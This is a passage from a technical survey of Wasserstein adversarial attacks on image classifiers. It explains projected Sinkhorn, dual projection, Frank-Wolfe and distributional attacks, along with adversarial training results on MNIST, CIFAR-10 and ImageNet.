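W(x, z) = Σᵢ |(x₁ + … + xᵢ) − (z₁ + … + zᵢ)|

Each term is the mass that has to cross the boundary between pixel i and the next one. For the shift, the terms are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0 and 0, which add up to 1. For the even spread, they are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0, which add up to 1.5.

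The two measures therefore rank the changes in opposite orders. An L-infinity budget of 1/4 allows the even spread, which turns the pattern into uniform gray, but not the shift, while a Wasserstein budget of 1.25 allows only the shift. The Wasserstein attacker also can't brighten one pixel without darkening another, so changing a black area far from any bright pixel uses much of the budget.

### Projecting with Sinkhorn iterations

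For an L-infinity or L2 budget, PGD's projection can be computed with one short formula. For a Wasserstein budget, even measuring the distance requires searching over a table with n² entries for an image of n pixels. That is about 615,000 entries for an MNIST digit and 2.5 billion for a grayscale image of 224 by 224 pixels. Wong and colleagues made the projection practical with two shortcuts.

The first is to solve a slightly different problem. Let x be the original image, w the image after a gradient step, and z the projected image. Among all plans that start from x, end at z and cost at most ε, their method looks for the one that minimizes

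½ ‖w − z‖₂² + (1/λ) Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ

The first term keeps z close to w, as a projection should. The second is an entropy term, which is lowest when each pixel's mass spreads over many destinations. The larger λ is, the less the entropy term counts. λ was 1,000 in the MNIST experiments and 3,000 in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

The entropy term is useful because it fixes the form of the solution. The method of Lagrange multipliers shows that the best plan must be

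Πᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ) · Kᵢⱼ · exp(βⱼ), where Kᵢⱼ = exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1)

The algorithm now has to find only 2n + 1 numbers: an αᵢ for each pixel as a sender of mass, a βⱼ for each pixel as a receiver, and a single ψ that acts as a price on distance. It updates them in turn, each time holding the others fixed:

1. Set αᵢ = log xᵢ − log Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ exp(βⱼ). The mass leaving each pixel then equals the mass it had in the original image.
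2. Set βⱼ = λwⱼ − W(λ exp(λwⱼ) Σᵢ exp(αᵢ) Kᵢⱼ). Here W is not the distance but the Lambert function, the inverse of f(t) = t·eᵗ. The mass arriving at each pixel then equals wⱼ − βⱼ/λ, the current estimate of the projected image.
3. Change ψ by t · (Σᵢⱼ ΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ − ε) / Σᵢⱼ ΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ². If the plan costs more than the budget, the price of distance rises, and if it costs less, the price falls. The factor t is small enough to keep ψ from going below zero.

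When the numbers stop changing, the projected image is z = w − β/λ. Steps 1 and 2 adapt the Sinkhorn iteration, an established method that approximates Wasserstein distances by rescaling the rows and columns of a table until both have the right sums. Wong and colleagues call their version the projected Sinkhorn iteration. Its result lies inside the ball but may not be the point nearest to w.

The second shortcut, local transport, lets mass move only within a square of 5 by 5 pixels around its starting point. Each pixel then has 25 possible destinations, and the table for the 224 by 224 image shrinks from 2.5 billion entries to about 1.25 million. In color images, mass also has to stay in its own color channel. Both rules only restrict the attacker, so any image the attack finds is still within the original Wasserstein limit. On CIFAR-10, projecting 100 images took 30 to 40 rounds of updates,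 at about 0.02 seconds per round. Larger squares worked about as well, but a 3 by 3 square weakened the attack, which then could not push the accuracy of one robust MNIST model below 41%.

### The first results

Wong and colleagues combined this projection with the sign step from L-infinity attacks. They started with a small radius and enlarged it every ten steps until the model made a mistake or the attack ran out of steps. On CIFAR-10, an undefended network's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 3% at a radius of 0.1. A radius of 0.01 made it misclassify a quarter of the images. The attack needed much larger changes to fool MNIST models, succeeding on half of the digits at a radius of 0.5 and on 94% at a radius of 1. Rounding every pixel to black or white, a simple defense that blocks many L-infinity attacks on MNIST, helped only slightly.

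They then used the attack for adversarial training. To save time, they ran at most 50 steps per image, let the radius grow from 0.01 to as much as 0.38, and trained on the first adversarial example they found. They preferred a growing radius because a model trained at a single radius may fail abruptly when an attacker goes slightly beyond it. The trained CIFAR-10 network kept 76% accuracy at a radius of 0.1, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.7% to 80.7%. A smaller network, trained to be provably robust to L-infinity changes of up to 2/255, had 61% accuracy at the same radius, compared with 66% on unaltered images.

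Both robust results looked encouraging, but they were only as reliable as the attack behind them.

### Dimmed images and clipped pixels

A year later, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) showed in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* that this definition of distance ignores overall brightness. Dividing each image by its total brightness makes a dim copy identical to the original, so the distance between them is zero. When they divided every pixel value in the MNIST test set by 30, the model that Wong and colleagues had trained against Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of the digits. The original attack never exploited this, because its code restored the original brightness after each projection. But the definition still allowed dimmed images, so nobody could claim robustness over the whole Wasserstein ball.

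The attack itself also had a flaw. Moving mass onto a bright pixel can raise its value above 1, the maximum an image file can hold, and the original code clipped such pixels to 1. Clipping doesn't increase the L-infinity or L2 distance from the original image, but it removes mass, which can increase the Wasserstein distance.

Suppose that a strip of six pixels has brightness values of 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The attacker moves the 0.5 from the second pixel to the first. This moves a fifth of the total brightness by one pixel, so the Wasserstein distance from the original is 0.2. The first pixel now holds 1.5, and clipping cuts it to 1, which leaves 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The right end's share of the total has risen from 40% to 50%. To match the new shares, a tenth of the original total would have to move four pixels to the right and another tenth one pixel to the left, so clipping has raised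 the distance from 0.2 to 0.5.

The original attack rarely exceeded its budget in this way because it often used less than half of the budget. Hu and colleagues found that with stronger attacks that reach the edge of the ball, clipping left images over budget by 50% on average and by more than 200% in some cases.

Their corrected ball closes both gaps:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : W(x, x′) ≤ ε, Σᵢ x′ᵢ = Σᵢ xᵢ, and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel }

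To project onto it, they added a ceiling to the Sinkhorn problem: no pixel's mass may exceed r, the share of the total brightness that a fully white pixel would have. The ceiling brings in one more number per pixel:

φⱼ = max(0, λ(wⱼ − r) − βⱼ)

The variable φ is zero unless the pixel would exceed the ceiling. The projected image becomes z = w − (β + φ)/λ, which needs no clipping. The extra constraint increased the time to attack the MNIST test set from 34 to 78 minutes. Starting each projection from the previous step's values of α, β, ψ and φ reduced it to 38 minutes.

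### A better gradient step

Once they had a safe projection, Hu and colleagues made the attack stronger by changing the gradient step. A Wasserstein limit, like an L2 limit, is shared by all the pixels, and a sign step uses as much of it on pixels that hardly affect the loss as on those that affect it most. They therefore stepped along the gradient itself. They also took much larger steps, which could change a single pixel by up to 6% of the image's total mass.

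They tested each change on the models that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks. Their tables give the radius multiplied by the number of pixels. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so a value of 100 means a radius of about 0.13, and 500 means about 0.64.

| Attack | MNIST accuracy at 100 | MNIST accuracy at 500 | CIFAR-10 accuracy at 100 | CIFAR-10 accuracy at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
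| Original | 94% | 83% | 82% | 80% |
| With larger steps | 88% | 12% | 55% | 1% |
| With larger steps along the gradient | 39% | 1% | 20% | 1% |

The defended models had looked robust mainly because the attack used to test them was weak. When Hu and colleagues trained new models against their own attack, accuracy at a scaled radius of 100 was 81% on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure may overstate robustness, because that model's accuracy fell to 43% at a radius of 200 and then stayed there up to 1,600. Accuracy should keep falling as the radius grows, so the plateau suggests that the attack had stalled.

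### Exact projection

Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, traced much of the original attack's weakness to its projection step. They generated two random 400-pixel images at a distance of 0.797 and projected one onto balls around the other. With a radius of 0.5, an exact projection should put the image on the edge of the ball, at distance 0.5. Projected Sinkhorn put it at distances from 0.267 to 0.437, depending on the weight of the entropy term. With a radius of 1, the image was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but projected Sinkhorn moved it to distances between 0.356 and 0.555.

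In an attack that uses this projection, each gradient step moves the image away from the original, and each projection pulls it back too far. With small steps, the image stays near the center of the ball, which explains why larger steps had helped so much. A weaker entropy term makes the projection more accurate but requires more rounds, and a term that is too weak causes numerical errors.

Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by attacking the transport plan rather than the image. The attacked image is just the column sums of the plan, so they could write the task as

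choose Π to maximize L(θ, column sums of Π, y)

with no negative entries, with row i adding up to xᵢ, and with a total cost of at most δ. Here x holds the original pixel values, and δ is ε times their sum. Raising Πᵢⱼ makes pixel j brighter, so its gradient is simply the ordinary gradient at pixel j.

PGD on the plan takes a gradient step to a new table G and then looks for the nearest table that obeys the rules. The cost limit is the only rule that ties the rows together. If a price λ per unit of cost replaces this limit, each row becomes a small problem of its own. (This λ is unrelated to the entropy weight in projected Sinkhorn.) The method, which they call dual projection, works as follows:

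1. Choose a price λ halfway between a lower and an upper bound.
2. Subtract λCᵢⱼ from each entry of G, so that long moves become less attractive.
3. Replace each row with the nearest row that has no negative entries and adds up to xᵢ. A standard algorithm does this exactly by sorting the entries.
4. Add up the cost of the resulting plan. If it exceeds the budget, λ becomes the new lower bound. Otherwise it becomes the new upper bound.
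5. Repeat until the bounds nearly meet.

Each round halves the gap between the bounds, and 15 rounds were usually enough in the experiments. The result matches the exact projection to within a small numerical tolerance.

### The Frank-Wolfe attack

Their other attack needs no projection at all. It uses the Frank-Wolfe method, an optimization technique from 1956. At each step, the attacker pretends that the loss is linear, finds the allowed plan Π̂ that would raise it the most, and moves part of the way there:

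Π ← (1 − η) · Π + η · Π̂, with η = 2/(t + 1) at step t

A weighted average of two allowed plans is also allowed, so the attack can't leave the ball.

Finding Π̂ again comes down to choosing a price on distance. For each pixel i, the attacker would like to send all the mass to the pixel j with the highest value of gⱼ − λCᵢⱼ, where gⱼ is the gradient at pixel j. The trouble is ties. Take a white pixel next to a black one, with a budget that lets half of the white pixel's mass move. At the correct price, moving and staying are equally attractive, so the rule doesn't say how to divide the mass. A tiny rounding error could send all of it and use twice the budget. Wu and colleagues therefore added a small entropy term, which divides the mass smoothly:

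Π̂ᵢⱼ = xᵢ · exp((gⱼ − λCᵢⱼ)/γ) / Σₖ exp((gₖ − λCᵢₖ)/γ)

With γ at 0.001, nearly all the mass still goes to the best destinations.

Both attacks ignore the upper limit on pixel values while they run. A slower projection at the end restores it without losing any mass, which makes the attacks somewhat weaker but keeps their images valid. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of about 95%, the attacks compare as follows at a radius of 0.005:

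| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| PGD with projected Sinkhorn, original settings | 85.7% |
| PGD with projected Sinkhorn, best entropy weight that ran without errors | 65.6% |
| Frank-Wolfe | 3.7% |
| PGD with dual projection | 3.4% |

The first two rows even overstate the strength of projected Sinkhorn, because Wu and colleagues let it break the limit on pixel values. The last row is close to the 3% that Wong and colleagues had reported at a radius of 0.1, but the new attack needed only a twentieth of that radius, equivalent to moving 0.5% of the brightness by one pixel.

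The exact attacks were also fast enough for larger photographs. On 100 ImageNet images, both cut the network's accuracy from 72% to 7% at the same radius, while the best run of projected Sinkhorn cut it to 38.1%. A round of dual projection took about half as long as a Sinkhorn round on ImageNet and a fifth to a seventh as long on the smaller datasets. Frank-Wolfe was two to three times faster than dual projection. It was slightly weaker than PGD in most tests, but its default step sizes worked without tuning.

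### Why the changes seemed to follow the shapes in the image

When Wong and colleagues plotted the changes their attack made, they could recognize the outlines of digits and objects. They took this as a sign that Wasserstein attacks follow the structure of an image, while L-infinity attacks scatter noise over the background.

Wu and colleagues showed that most of this effect came from the entropy term. Their exact attacks changed only a few pixels and did not trace outlines. When they increased the entropy term in the Frank-Wolfe attack, the outlines reappeared.

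The reason is that a strong entropy term makes every pixel share its mass with its neighbors. Take a row of pixels with brightness 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, in which each pixel gives a tenth of its brightness to the neighbor on either side. A pixel in the middle of the bright part gives away 0.18 and receives 0.18, so it doesn't change. The last bright pixel gives away 0.18 but receives only 0.10, so it loses 0.08, while the first dark pixel gains 0.08. All the visible change is at the edge, which means the attack was partly blurring the picture. Wong and colleagues had already seen an extreme case, in which setting λ to 1 or 10 made the projection blur the digits so badly that the attack produced no adversarial examples.

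Part of their observation still holds for an exact attack, which can only move brightness already in the image and so leaves a black background mostly unchanged. Within the bright areas, however, the limit on Wasserstein distance doesn't force the changes to follow the content of the image.

### Training against the stronger attacks

Training a model against a weak attack can make it more vulnerable to a stronger one than if it had received no such training. On MNIST, Wu and colleagues ran dual projection at a radius of 0.1 against two networks. An undefended network kept 63.4% accuracy, while one that Wong and colleagues had trained against projected Sinkhorn kept only 1.1%, although it still scored 95% against projected Sinkhorn. On CIFAR-10, the earlier training did help. At a radius of 0.005, the defended network's lowest accuracy was 41.2%, compared with 3.4% for the undefended one.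 But the same kind of training had appeared to give 76% accuracy at a radius of 0.1, which is 20 times as large.

Wu and colleagues then trained their own models with the Frank-Wolfe attack, which they chose for its speed. They compared the lowest accuracy that any of the three attacks (projected Sinkhorn, dual projection and Frank-Wolfe) could find:

| Dataset and radius | Trained against projected Sinkhorn | Trained against Frank-Wolfe |
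|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 41.2% | 56.8% |
| MNIST, 0.5 | 0.6% | 59.7% |

The new model also had slightly higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 82.6% compared with 81.7%. The CIFAR-10 comparison is not entirely even, because the new model trained at exactly the radius used in the test, while the older one trained with radii from 0.01 to 0.38. On MNIST, the new model trained at 0.3 and was tested at 0.5, and the gap between the models is so wide that the choice of radius is unlikely to explain it.

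The exact attacks can fail too. Under the Frank-Wolfe attack, the older MNIST model's accuracy after the final correction of pixel values rose from 4.8% at a radius of 0.1 to 39.6% at 0.5. True robust accuracy can't rise with the radius, since every image allowed at 0.1 is also allowed at 0.5. Wu and colleagues attribute the rise to the final correction, which can undo much of the attack's effect. This is a reason for testers to run both attacks.

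### Flows between neighboring pixels

A later attack, described by Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021) in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, replaces the transport plan with the flows of mass between each pixel and its immediate neighbors, so a long move becomes a chain of short ones. An MNIST digit has 1,512 such flows, compared with about 615,000 entries in a full plan. If the distance between pixels is measured along rows and columns, the Wasserstein distance equals the smallest total flow that turns one image into the other. Levine and Feizi had earlier used this fact to build the first defense with a guarantee against Wasserstein attacks.

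Wegel and colleagues ran PGD on the flows. With at most 30 steps per image, their attack was about 160 times faster than Wong and colleagues' attack, but the changes it needed were about 1.2 times larger. Wegel and colleagues describe these as first experiments and didn't compare their attack with the exact ones.

### Comparing radii between papers

Papers scale Wasserstein distance differently, so the same number can stand for very different budgets. Suppose an attacker moves 10% of the brightness in every color channel of a CIFAR-10 image one pixel to the right. Wong and colleagues and Wu and colleagues would call this a distance of 0.1. Hu and colleagues define the distance as a sum over the three channels, which gives 0.3, and in their tables they multiply that by the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the table entry would be about 307.

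The Wasserstein distance also depends on how the distance between pixels is measured. A diagonal move to the next pixel is 1.41 pixels long in a straight line and 2 along rows and columns. Levine and Feizi point out that the two versions differ by at most a factor of the square root of 2, and they scale their results to allow for it. Some authors also raise the distance to a power, which gives long moves more weight.

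The effect of a given Wasserstein radius depends on image size because distances are measured in pixels. One pixel is 1/32 of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but 1/224 of the width of a typical ImageNet input, so shifting an object by the same fraction of the picture counts as seven times the distance in the larger image. A radius chosen for one resolution therefore needs converting before it can be applied to another.

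### Shifts, rotations and blur

Part of the case for Wasserstein budgets was that they cover distortions that real cameras produce. A model trained against Wasserstein attacks might then cope better with such distortions. Hu and colleagues tested this by applying fixed shifts, rotations and blurs to the test images and comparing their Wasserstein-trained models with ordinary ones:

| Change to the image | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, Wasserstein-trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, Wasserstein-trained |
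|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 92.8% | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| Shift by 20% of the width | 48.3% | 49.3% | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| Rotation by 20° | 91.9% | 79.1% | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| Blur, 3 pixels wide | 98.6% | 88.0% | 35.1% | 69.5% |
| Blur, 7 pixels wide | 62.4% | 58.4% | 15.4% | 24.7% |

Training rarely helped. Hu and colleagues say it did so only for blur on CIFAR-10, although their figures also show a gain of 6.5 points for the largest rotation on that dataset. In most other rows, the trained model did worse because it started from a lower clean accuracy.

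One explanation is that these distortions are much larger than anything the models can resist. Shifting a whole image by one pixel moves all of its mass by one pixel, so the Wasserstein distance is about 1, which is 200 times the radius at which exact attacks defeat an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Hu and colleagues measured distances of 0.5 on MNIST and 0.8 on CIFAR-10 for a rotation of only 5°. Local transport within a 5 by 5 square also can't represent a shift of more than two pixels, and a shift of 20% of an MNIST image's width is more than five. A small Wasserstein limit is thus less natural than it sounds, since it excludes a harmless one-pixel shift but allows rearrangements that cause misclassification.

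Hu and colleagues also argue that the Wasserstein ball contains far too many other changes. In a shift or a rotation, neighboring pixels move together, while a Wasserstein attacker can send them in opposite directions. A model has to resist all of these changes, though most never occur in practice. They suggest limiting how much the moves may vary across the image, but the set of allowed plans would then no longer be convex, and the projection methods depend on convexity. When a developer already knows which shifts and rotations to expect, Hu and colleagues consider training on shifted and rotated copies of the images effective.

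## What changes when one Wasserstein budget covers a whole dataset?

Researchers also use "Wasserstein attack" for distributional attacks, which move probability between whole images, whereas the pixel-level attacks described above move brightness between the pixels of one image. In a test set of 1,000 images, each image has a probability of 1/1,000, and the attacker moves that probability from the original image to an altered one. The ordinary L-infinity or L2 distance between the two images measures the size of each change. One budget covers the whole set, so the attacker may change some images a lot and others not at all.

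### The worst case over nearby distributions

Let P be the distribution of the original images with their labels, and Q the distribution after the attack. If d is the distance that each portion of probability travels, the Wasserstein distance of order p is

Wₚ(P, Q) = min over transport plans of (average of dᵖ)^(1/p)

Changing an image's correct label has infinite cost, so the attacker can only alter the picture. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, write the worst-case risk of a model θ as

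Rₚ(θ; ε) = max of the average loss under Q, over all Q with Wₚ(P, Q) ≤ ε

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the worst-case risk is the highest error rate the attacker can cause, and robust accuracy is 1 minus that rate. Choosing θ to make the worst-case risk small is called Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization.

The order p determines how the budget combines the distances that the attacker moves each image. At p = 1 the budget limits the average distance, and at p = 2 the root mean square. A larger p gives more weight to the largest changes. At p = ∞ only the largest change counts, so no image may move farther than ε, which is the usual per-image budget.

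Suppose a model classifies four equally weighted images correctly, and their distances to the nearest misclassified image are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. With a per-image budget of 0.03, the attacker can cause an error only on the first image, so the error rate is 25%. With an average budget of 0.03, the four images share a total of 0.12, and the attacker starts with those that need the smallest changes. The first two images use 0.07, and the remaining 0.05 is enough to move half of the third image's probability, which is equivalent to altering that image with probability 1/2. The error rate is therefore 2.5/4, or 62.5%.

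| Budget | Error rate at 0.03 | Budget needed for 100% error |
|---|---|---|
| Per image (p = ∞) | 25% | 0.30 |
| Root mean square (p = 2) | 51.75% | 0.16 |
| Average (p = 1) | 62.5% | 0.12 |

Le and colleagues credit this view of the problem, known as a fractional knapsack, to Ho-Nguyen and Wright. In a test set of thousands of images, the attacker has to split at most one, so the fractions hardly matter. Finding the distances is harder, because nobody can compute them exactly for a large network.

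### Training with a price on distance

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoided searching over distributions by replacing the budget with a price γ. For each image x, the attacker looks for the altered image x′ with the highest loss after paying for the change:

φ(x) = max over x′ of [ L(θ, x′, y) − γ · c(x, x′) ]

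In their experiments, c is the squared L2 distance. A duality theorem connects the price to a budget ρ on the average cost:

worst-case average loss = min over γ ≥ 0 of [ γρ + average of φ(x) ]

For the four images, suppose each error adds a loss of 1 and moving an image incurs a penalty of γ times the distance moved. With γ = 10, changing the answer gives a net gain of 0.8 on the first image, 0.5 on the second and nothing on the other two, for an average of 0.325. Adding γρ = 10 × 0.03 gives 0.625, the error rate found above. Using γ = 5 gives 0.6875, and γ = 20 gives 0.75. Every nonnegative γ gives an upper bound on the worst-case error rate, and the smallest of these bounds equals it.

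Training alternates between altering each image by gradient ascent on the penalized loss (15 steps in the experiments) and updating the weights using the altered images. If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough compared with its curvature, the penalized loss has a single peak and gradient ascent is sure to find it, a guarantee that PGD lacks. The common ReLU activation isn't smooth because it has a kink at zero, so Sinha and colleagues used a smooth alternative called ELU.

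The resulting certificate bounds only the average loss, not the loss on any particular image. With high probability, the average loss under any distribution within ρ of the true one is at most the sum of γρ, the average of φ over the training images, and a statistical error term. Sinha and colleagues concede that the error term may be too large for security-critical uses, and they leave it out of their plots. A version for a fixed test set doesn't need this term, but it covers only distributions near that test set.

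On MNIST, their network kept at least 99% clean accuracy and resisted small PGD attacks better than networks trained with FGSM, BIM or PGD. It did worse than the others against large attacks, which require a γ too low for the guarantee to hold. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, consider the need for a high γ a basic weakness. Useful bounds on a deep network's curvature are very hard to compute, and a γ high enough for the guarantee keeps the altered images so close to the originals that training on them is nearly the same as ordinary training.

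### An attack on the whole test set

Until 2023, researchers who trained models against distributional attackers still tested them with per-image attacks, according to Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*. Their own attack, W-PGD, extends PGD to a shared budget. For L-infinity distances and p = 2, image i with gradient gᵢ takes the step

xᵢ ← xᵢ + α · sign(gᵢ) · ‖gᵢ‖₁ / Υ, where Υ = √(average of ‖gᵢ‖₁² over all images)

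Each step has the same direction as in PGD, but steps are longer for images whose loss responds more strongly. If two images have gradients with L1 norms of 3 and 1, Υ is 2.24, and the steps are 1.34α and 0.45α, with a root mean square of α. A projection then keeps the whole set within the budget. At p = ∞, every step is α, which gives ordinary PGD.

A shared budget also calls for a different loss function. Cross-entropy keeps rising after an image is misclassified, so an attacker who maximizes it wastes budget on images that are already wrong. Bai and colleagues used a loss called ReDLR:

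ReDLR = −(correct logit − second-highest logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong. A misclassified image then has no gradient and stays where it is.

They ran the attack on leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist attack. For comparison, they used per-image results from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Average accuracies were:

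| Budget | AutoAttack, per image | W-PGD, cross-entropy | W-PGD, ReDLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 45.46% |
| L2, 0.5 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 61.69% |

A shared budget of ε allows everything that a per-image budget of ε allows, so the true accuracy under the shared budget can't be higher. The 61.32% therefore reflects a weak attack.

Υ also gives a quick estimate of robustness, because for a small budget the worst-case loss rises by about εΥ. Bai and colleagues used this to derive approximate upper and lower bounds on accuracy. Computing the bounds took less than 1.5 seconds per 100 images, compared with 3 to 40 minutes for AutoAttack. The approximation fails for larger budgets. At a budget of 8/255, the estimated lower bound for some models was higher than their accuracy under per-image attacks.

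### Training against a shared budget

Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, used W-PGD to fine-tune five RobustBench models. They built on TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a model's outputs on original and attacked images. Υ depends on the whole training set and changes with every weight update, so they estimated it from a random tenth of the images and gave each batch a share of the budget in proportion to its gradients. They used ReDLR for the attack but cross-entropy for the weight updates, because ReDLR has zero gradient on the images the model needs to learn from.

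Fine-tuning took at most 20 passes through 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 at p = 2. The table gives accuracy before and after:

| Data used in earlier training | Clean | Per-image attack | Distributional attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2019 model) | 84.9% → 83.7% | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 only (2024 model) | 86.5% → 85.4% | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
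| Extra photographs | 89.5% → 85.9% | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
| 20 million synthetic images, 200 passes | 92.2% → 88.9% | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
| 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 passes | 92.4% → 91.5% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

Every model became more robust to the distributional attack and lost some clean accuracy. The three trained on extra data also became less robust to per-image attacks. Bai and colleagues suggest that training from scratch against both kinds of attack might prevent this but would take much more computation. They measured distributional accuracy with the same kind of attack they used in training, so the gains could be smaller under a stronger attack.

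### Finding the distances first

A much stronger attack followed. Le and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in October 2025 and was revised in 2026, separate the search for misclassified images from the division of the budget:

1. For each correctly classified image, choose the wrong labels with the highest logits (three for CIFAR-10, five for CIFAR-100 and ten for ImageNet).
2. For each of these labels, take up to 16 steps of ε/4 that raise its logit relative to the correct one, and stop when the model makes a mistake.
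3. Narrow down the point where the answer changes by repeatedly halving the gap between the last correct image and the first wrong one. Keep the closest misclassified image.
4. Solve a linear program that decides how much of each image's probability to move, so that the error rate is as high as the budget allows.

The last step uses the same calculation as the four-image example. W-PGD, by contrast, moves all of each image's probability to a single end point, even if that point is well past the boundary or short of it.

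The table shows accuracy for one ResNet-18, a fairly small network, per dataset. The L-infinity budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and 4/255 for ImageNet:

| Dataset | Clean | AutoAttack, per image | W-PGD, p = 2 | Two-stage attack, p = 2 | Two-stage attack, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 55.5% | 46.7% | 25.2% | 12.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.5% | 27.7% | 14.5% | 4.1% | 2.0% |
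| ImageNet | 52.9% | 25.3% | 15.3% | 2.7% | 1.3% |

Much of the improvement comes from dividing the budget better. When Le and colleagues took their candidate images from W-PGD instead of their own search, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at p = 2 still fell to 31.4%. Their full attack produced the lowest accuracy at p = 2 on all 18 models they tested, except for a tie at zero on an undefended one. Accuracy under the full attack averaged 29.5% for ten CIFAR-10 models, 9.1% for four CIFAR-100 models and 17.7% for four ImageNet models. With a per-image budget, however, their search was weaker than AutoAttack, leaving the CIFAR-10 network with 58.5% accuracy, compared with 55.5% under AutoAttack. The search evidently misses some nearby images that the network misclassifies, so the true accuracy under a shared budget may be lower than these averages.

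These low figures don't mean that tiny changes defeat the models, because the attacker can offset large changes to some images by leaving others alone. Sixteen steps of ε/4 can take a CIFAR image as far as 32 gray levels from the original, four times the nominal budget.

### Why worst-case loss can rank models wrongly

Le and colleagues proved that lowering worst-case cross-entropy, the usual goal of distributional training, does not necessarily lower the error rate. In a simple example, the dataset has one image, there are two possible labels, and the attacker's average budget is ε. A cautious model gives the correct label a probability of 55% for every possible input, so it is never wrong and its loss is always 0.60. A confident model gives the correct label almost 100% everywhere except at one point, 1.25ε from the image, where it gives 49%. The budget allows the attacker to move 80% of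 the image's probability there, since 0.8 × 1.25ε = ε. The confident model then has an error rate of 80%, but its average loss is only 0.8 × 0.71, or 0.57, so worst-case cross-entropy ranks it above the cautious model.

According to the theorem, such reversals exist at every budget and for every p, and the gap in error rates can be arbitrarily close to 100 percentage points. A companion theorem identifies the only losses that always rank models correctly. For each label, these losses have one value for all right answers and another for all wrong ones, and the difference between the two is the same for every label. Cross-entropy doesn't meet this condition because it also depends on the model's confidence.

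A model that is wrong at a single isolated point is an artificial case, and the evidence from real networks is milder. Le and colleagues compared one model with eight others on the full CIFAR-10 test set. One of the eight had both higher robust accuracy and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the first model at every p they tried. They found complete reversals only on single images chosen for the purpose.

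Sinha and colleagues' certificate still limits the error rate, because a misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). If the worst-case average loss is at most 0.069, the error rate is at most 10%. But the model with the lower certified loss may not make fewer errors.

### Wasted transport

An attack that treats each image separately can also waste budget by sending images to the wrong destinations. In an example from Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, gradient ascent with a penalty on distance moves the point (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) and the point (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00), for a total squared distance of 36.6. Swapping the two destinations produces the same attacked distribution but reduces the total to 28.0. They prove that a perfect attacker always chooses destinations for which no such swap would reduce the total, a result that resembles Brenier's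 theorem on optimal transport.

They propose two remedies. In multi-start ascent, all the images in a batch share their candidate destinations, and each takes the best one for itself. The other method trains a second network to move the images, with a design that makes wasteful routes impossible (a Brenier map). They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with each method and attacked them with an L2 budget of 0.5 per image. They also tested them without an attack on two separately collected sets of photographs, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, and on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur:

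| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Corrupted, average | Corrupted, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.2% | 87.1% | 83.1% | 81.9% | 68.4% |
| PGD, per image | 90.1% | 50.3% | 80.3% | 76.8% | 79.9% | 70.1% |
| Price on distance | 90.1% | 48.9% | 80.3% | 76.2% | 79.2% | 69.7% |
| Multi-start ascent | 91.4% | 54.5% | 82.2% | 78.5% | 83.2% | 74.5% |
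| Brenier map | 91.4% | 57.7% | 82.6% | 80.1% | 82.8% | 74.0% |

The Brenier map added 7.4 points of robust accuracy over per-image PGD training, though it took about six times as long. The gain may come more from the new methods' different way of searching than from less wasted transport. Swapping destinations can't save anything if every image moves less than half the distance to its nearest neighbor, and small changes to photographs usually meet that condition. The measured waste was tiny, at 0.0008 in squared distance for the price-on-distance method. All of these models score well below the RobustBench average of 75.8% at the same budget, but Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues were not trying to set a record and say their methods can be combined with other training techniques.

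### An attacker or a shift in the data?

An average budget describes few real attackers. It would suit someone who controls a whole stream of images, wants as many errors as possible, knows in advance how hard each image is to attack, and can be detected only by the average change. But an inspector is more likely to notice the image that changed most than the average change, and someone who wants to alter one patient's scan gains nothing from budget left unused on other patients' scans.

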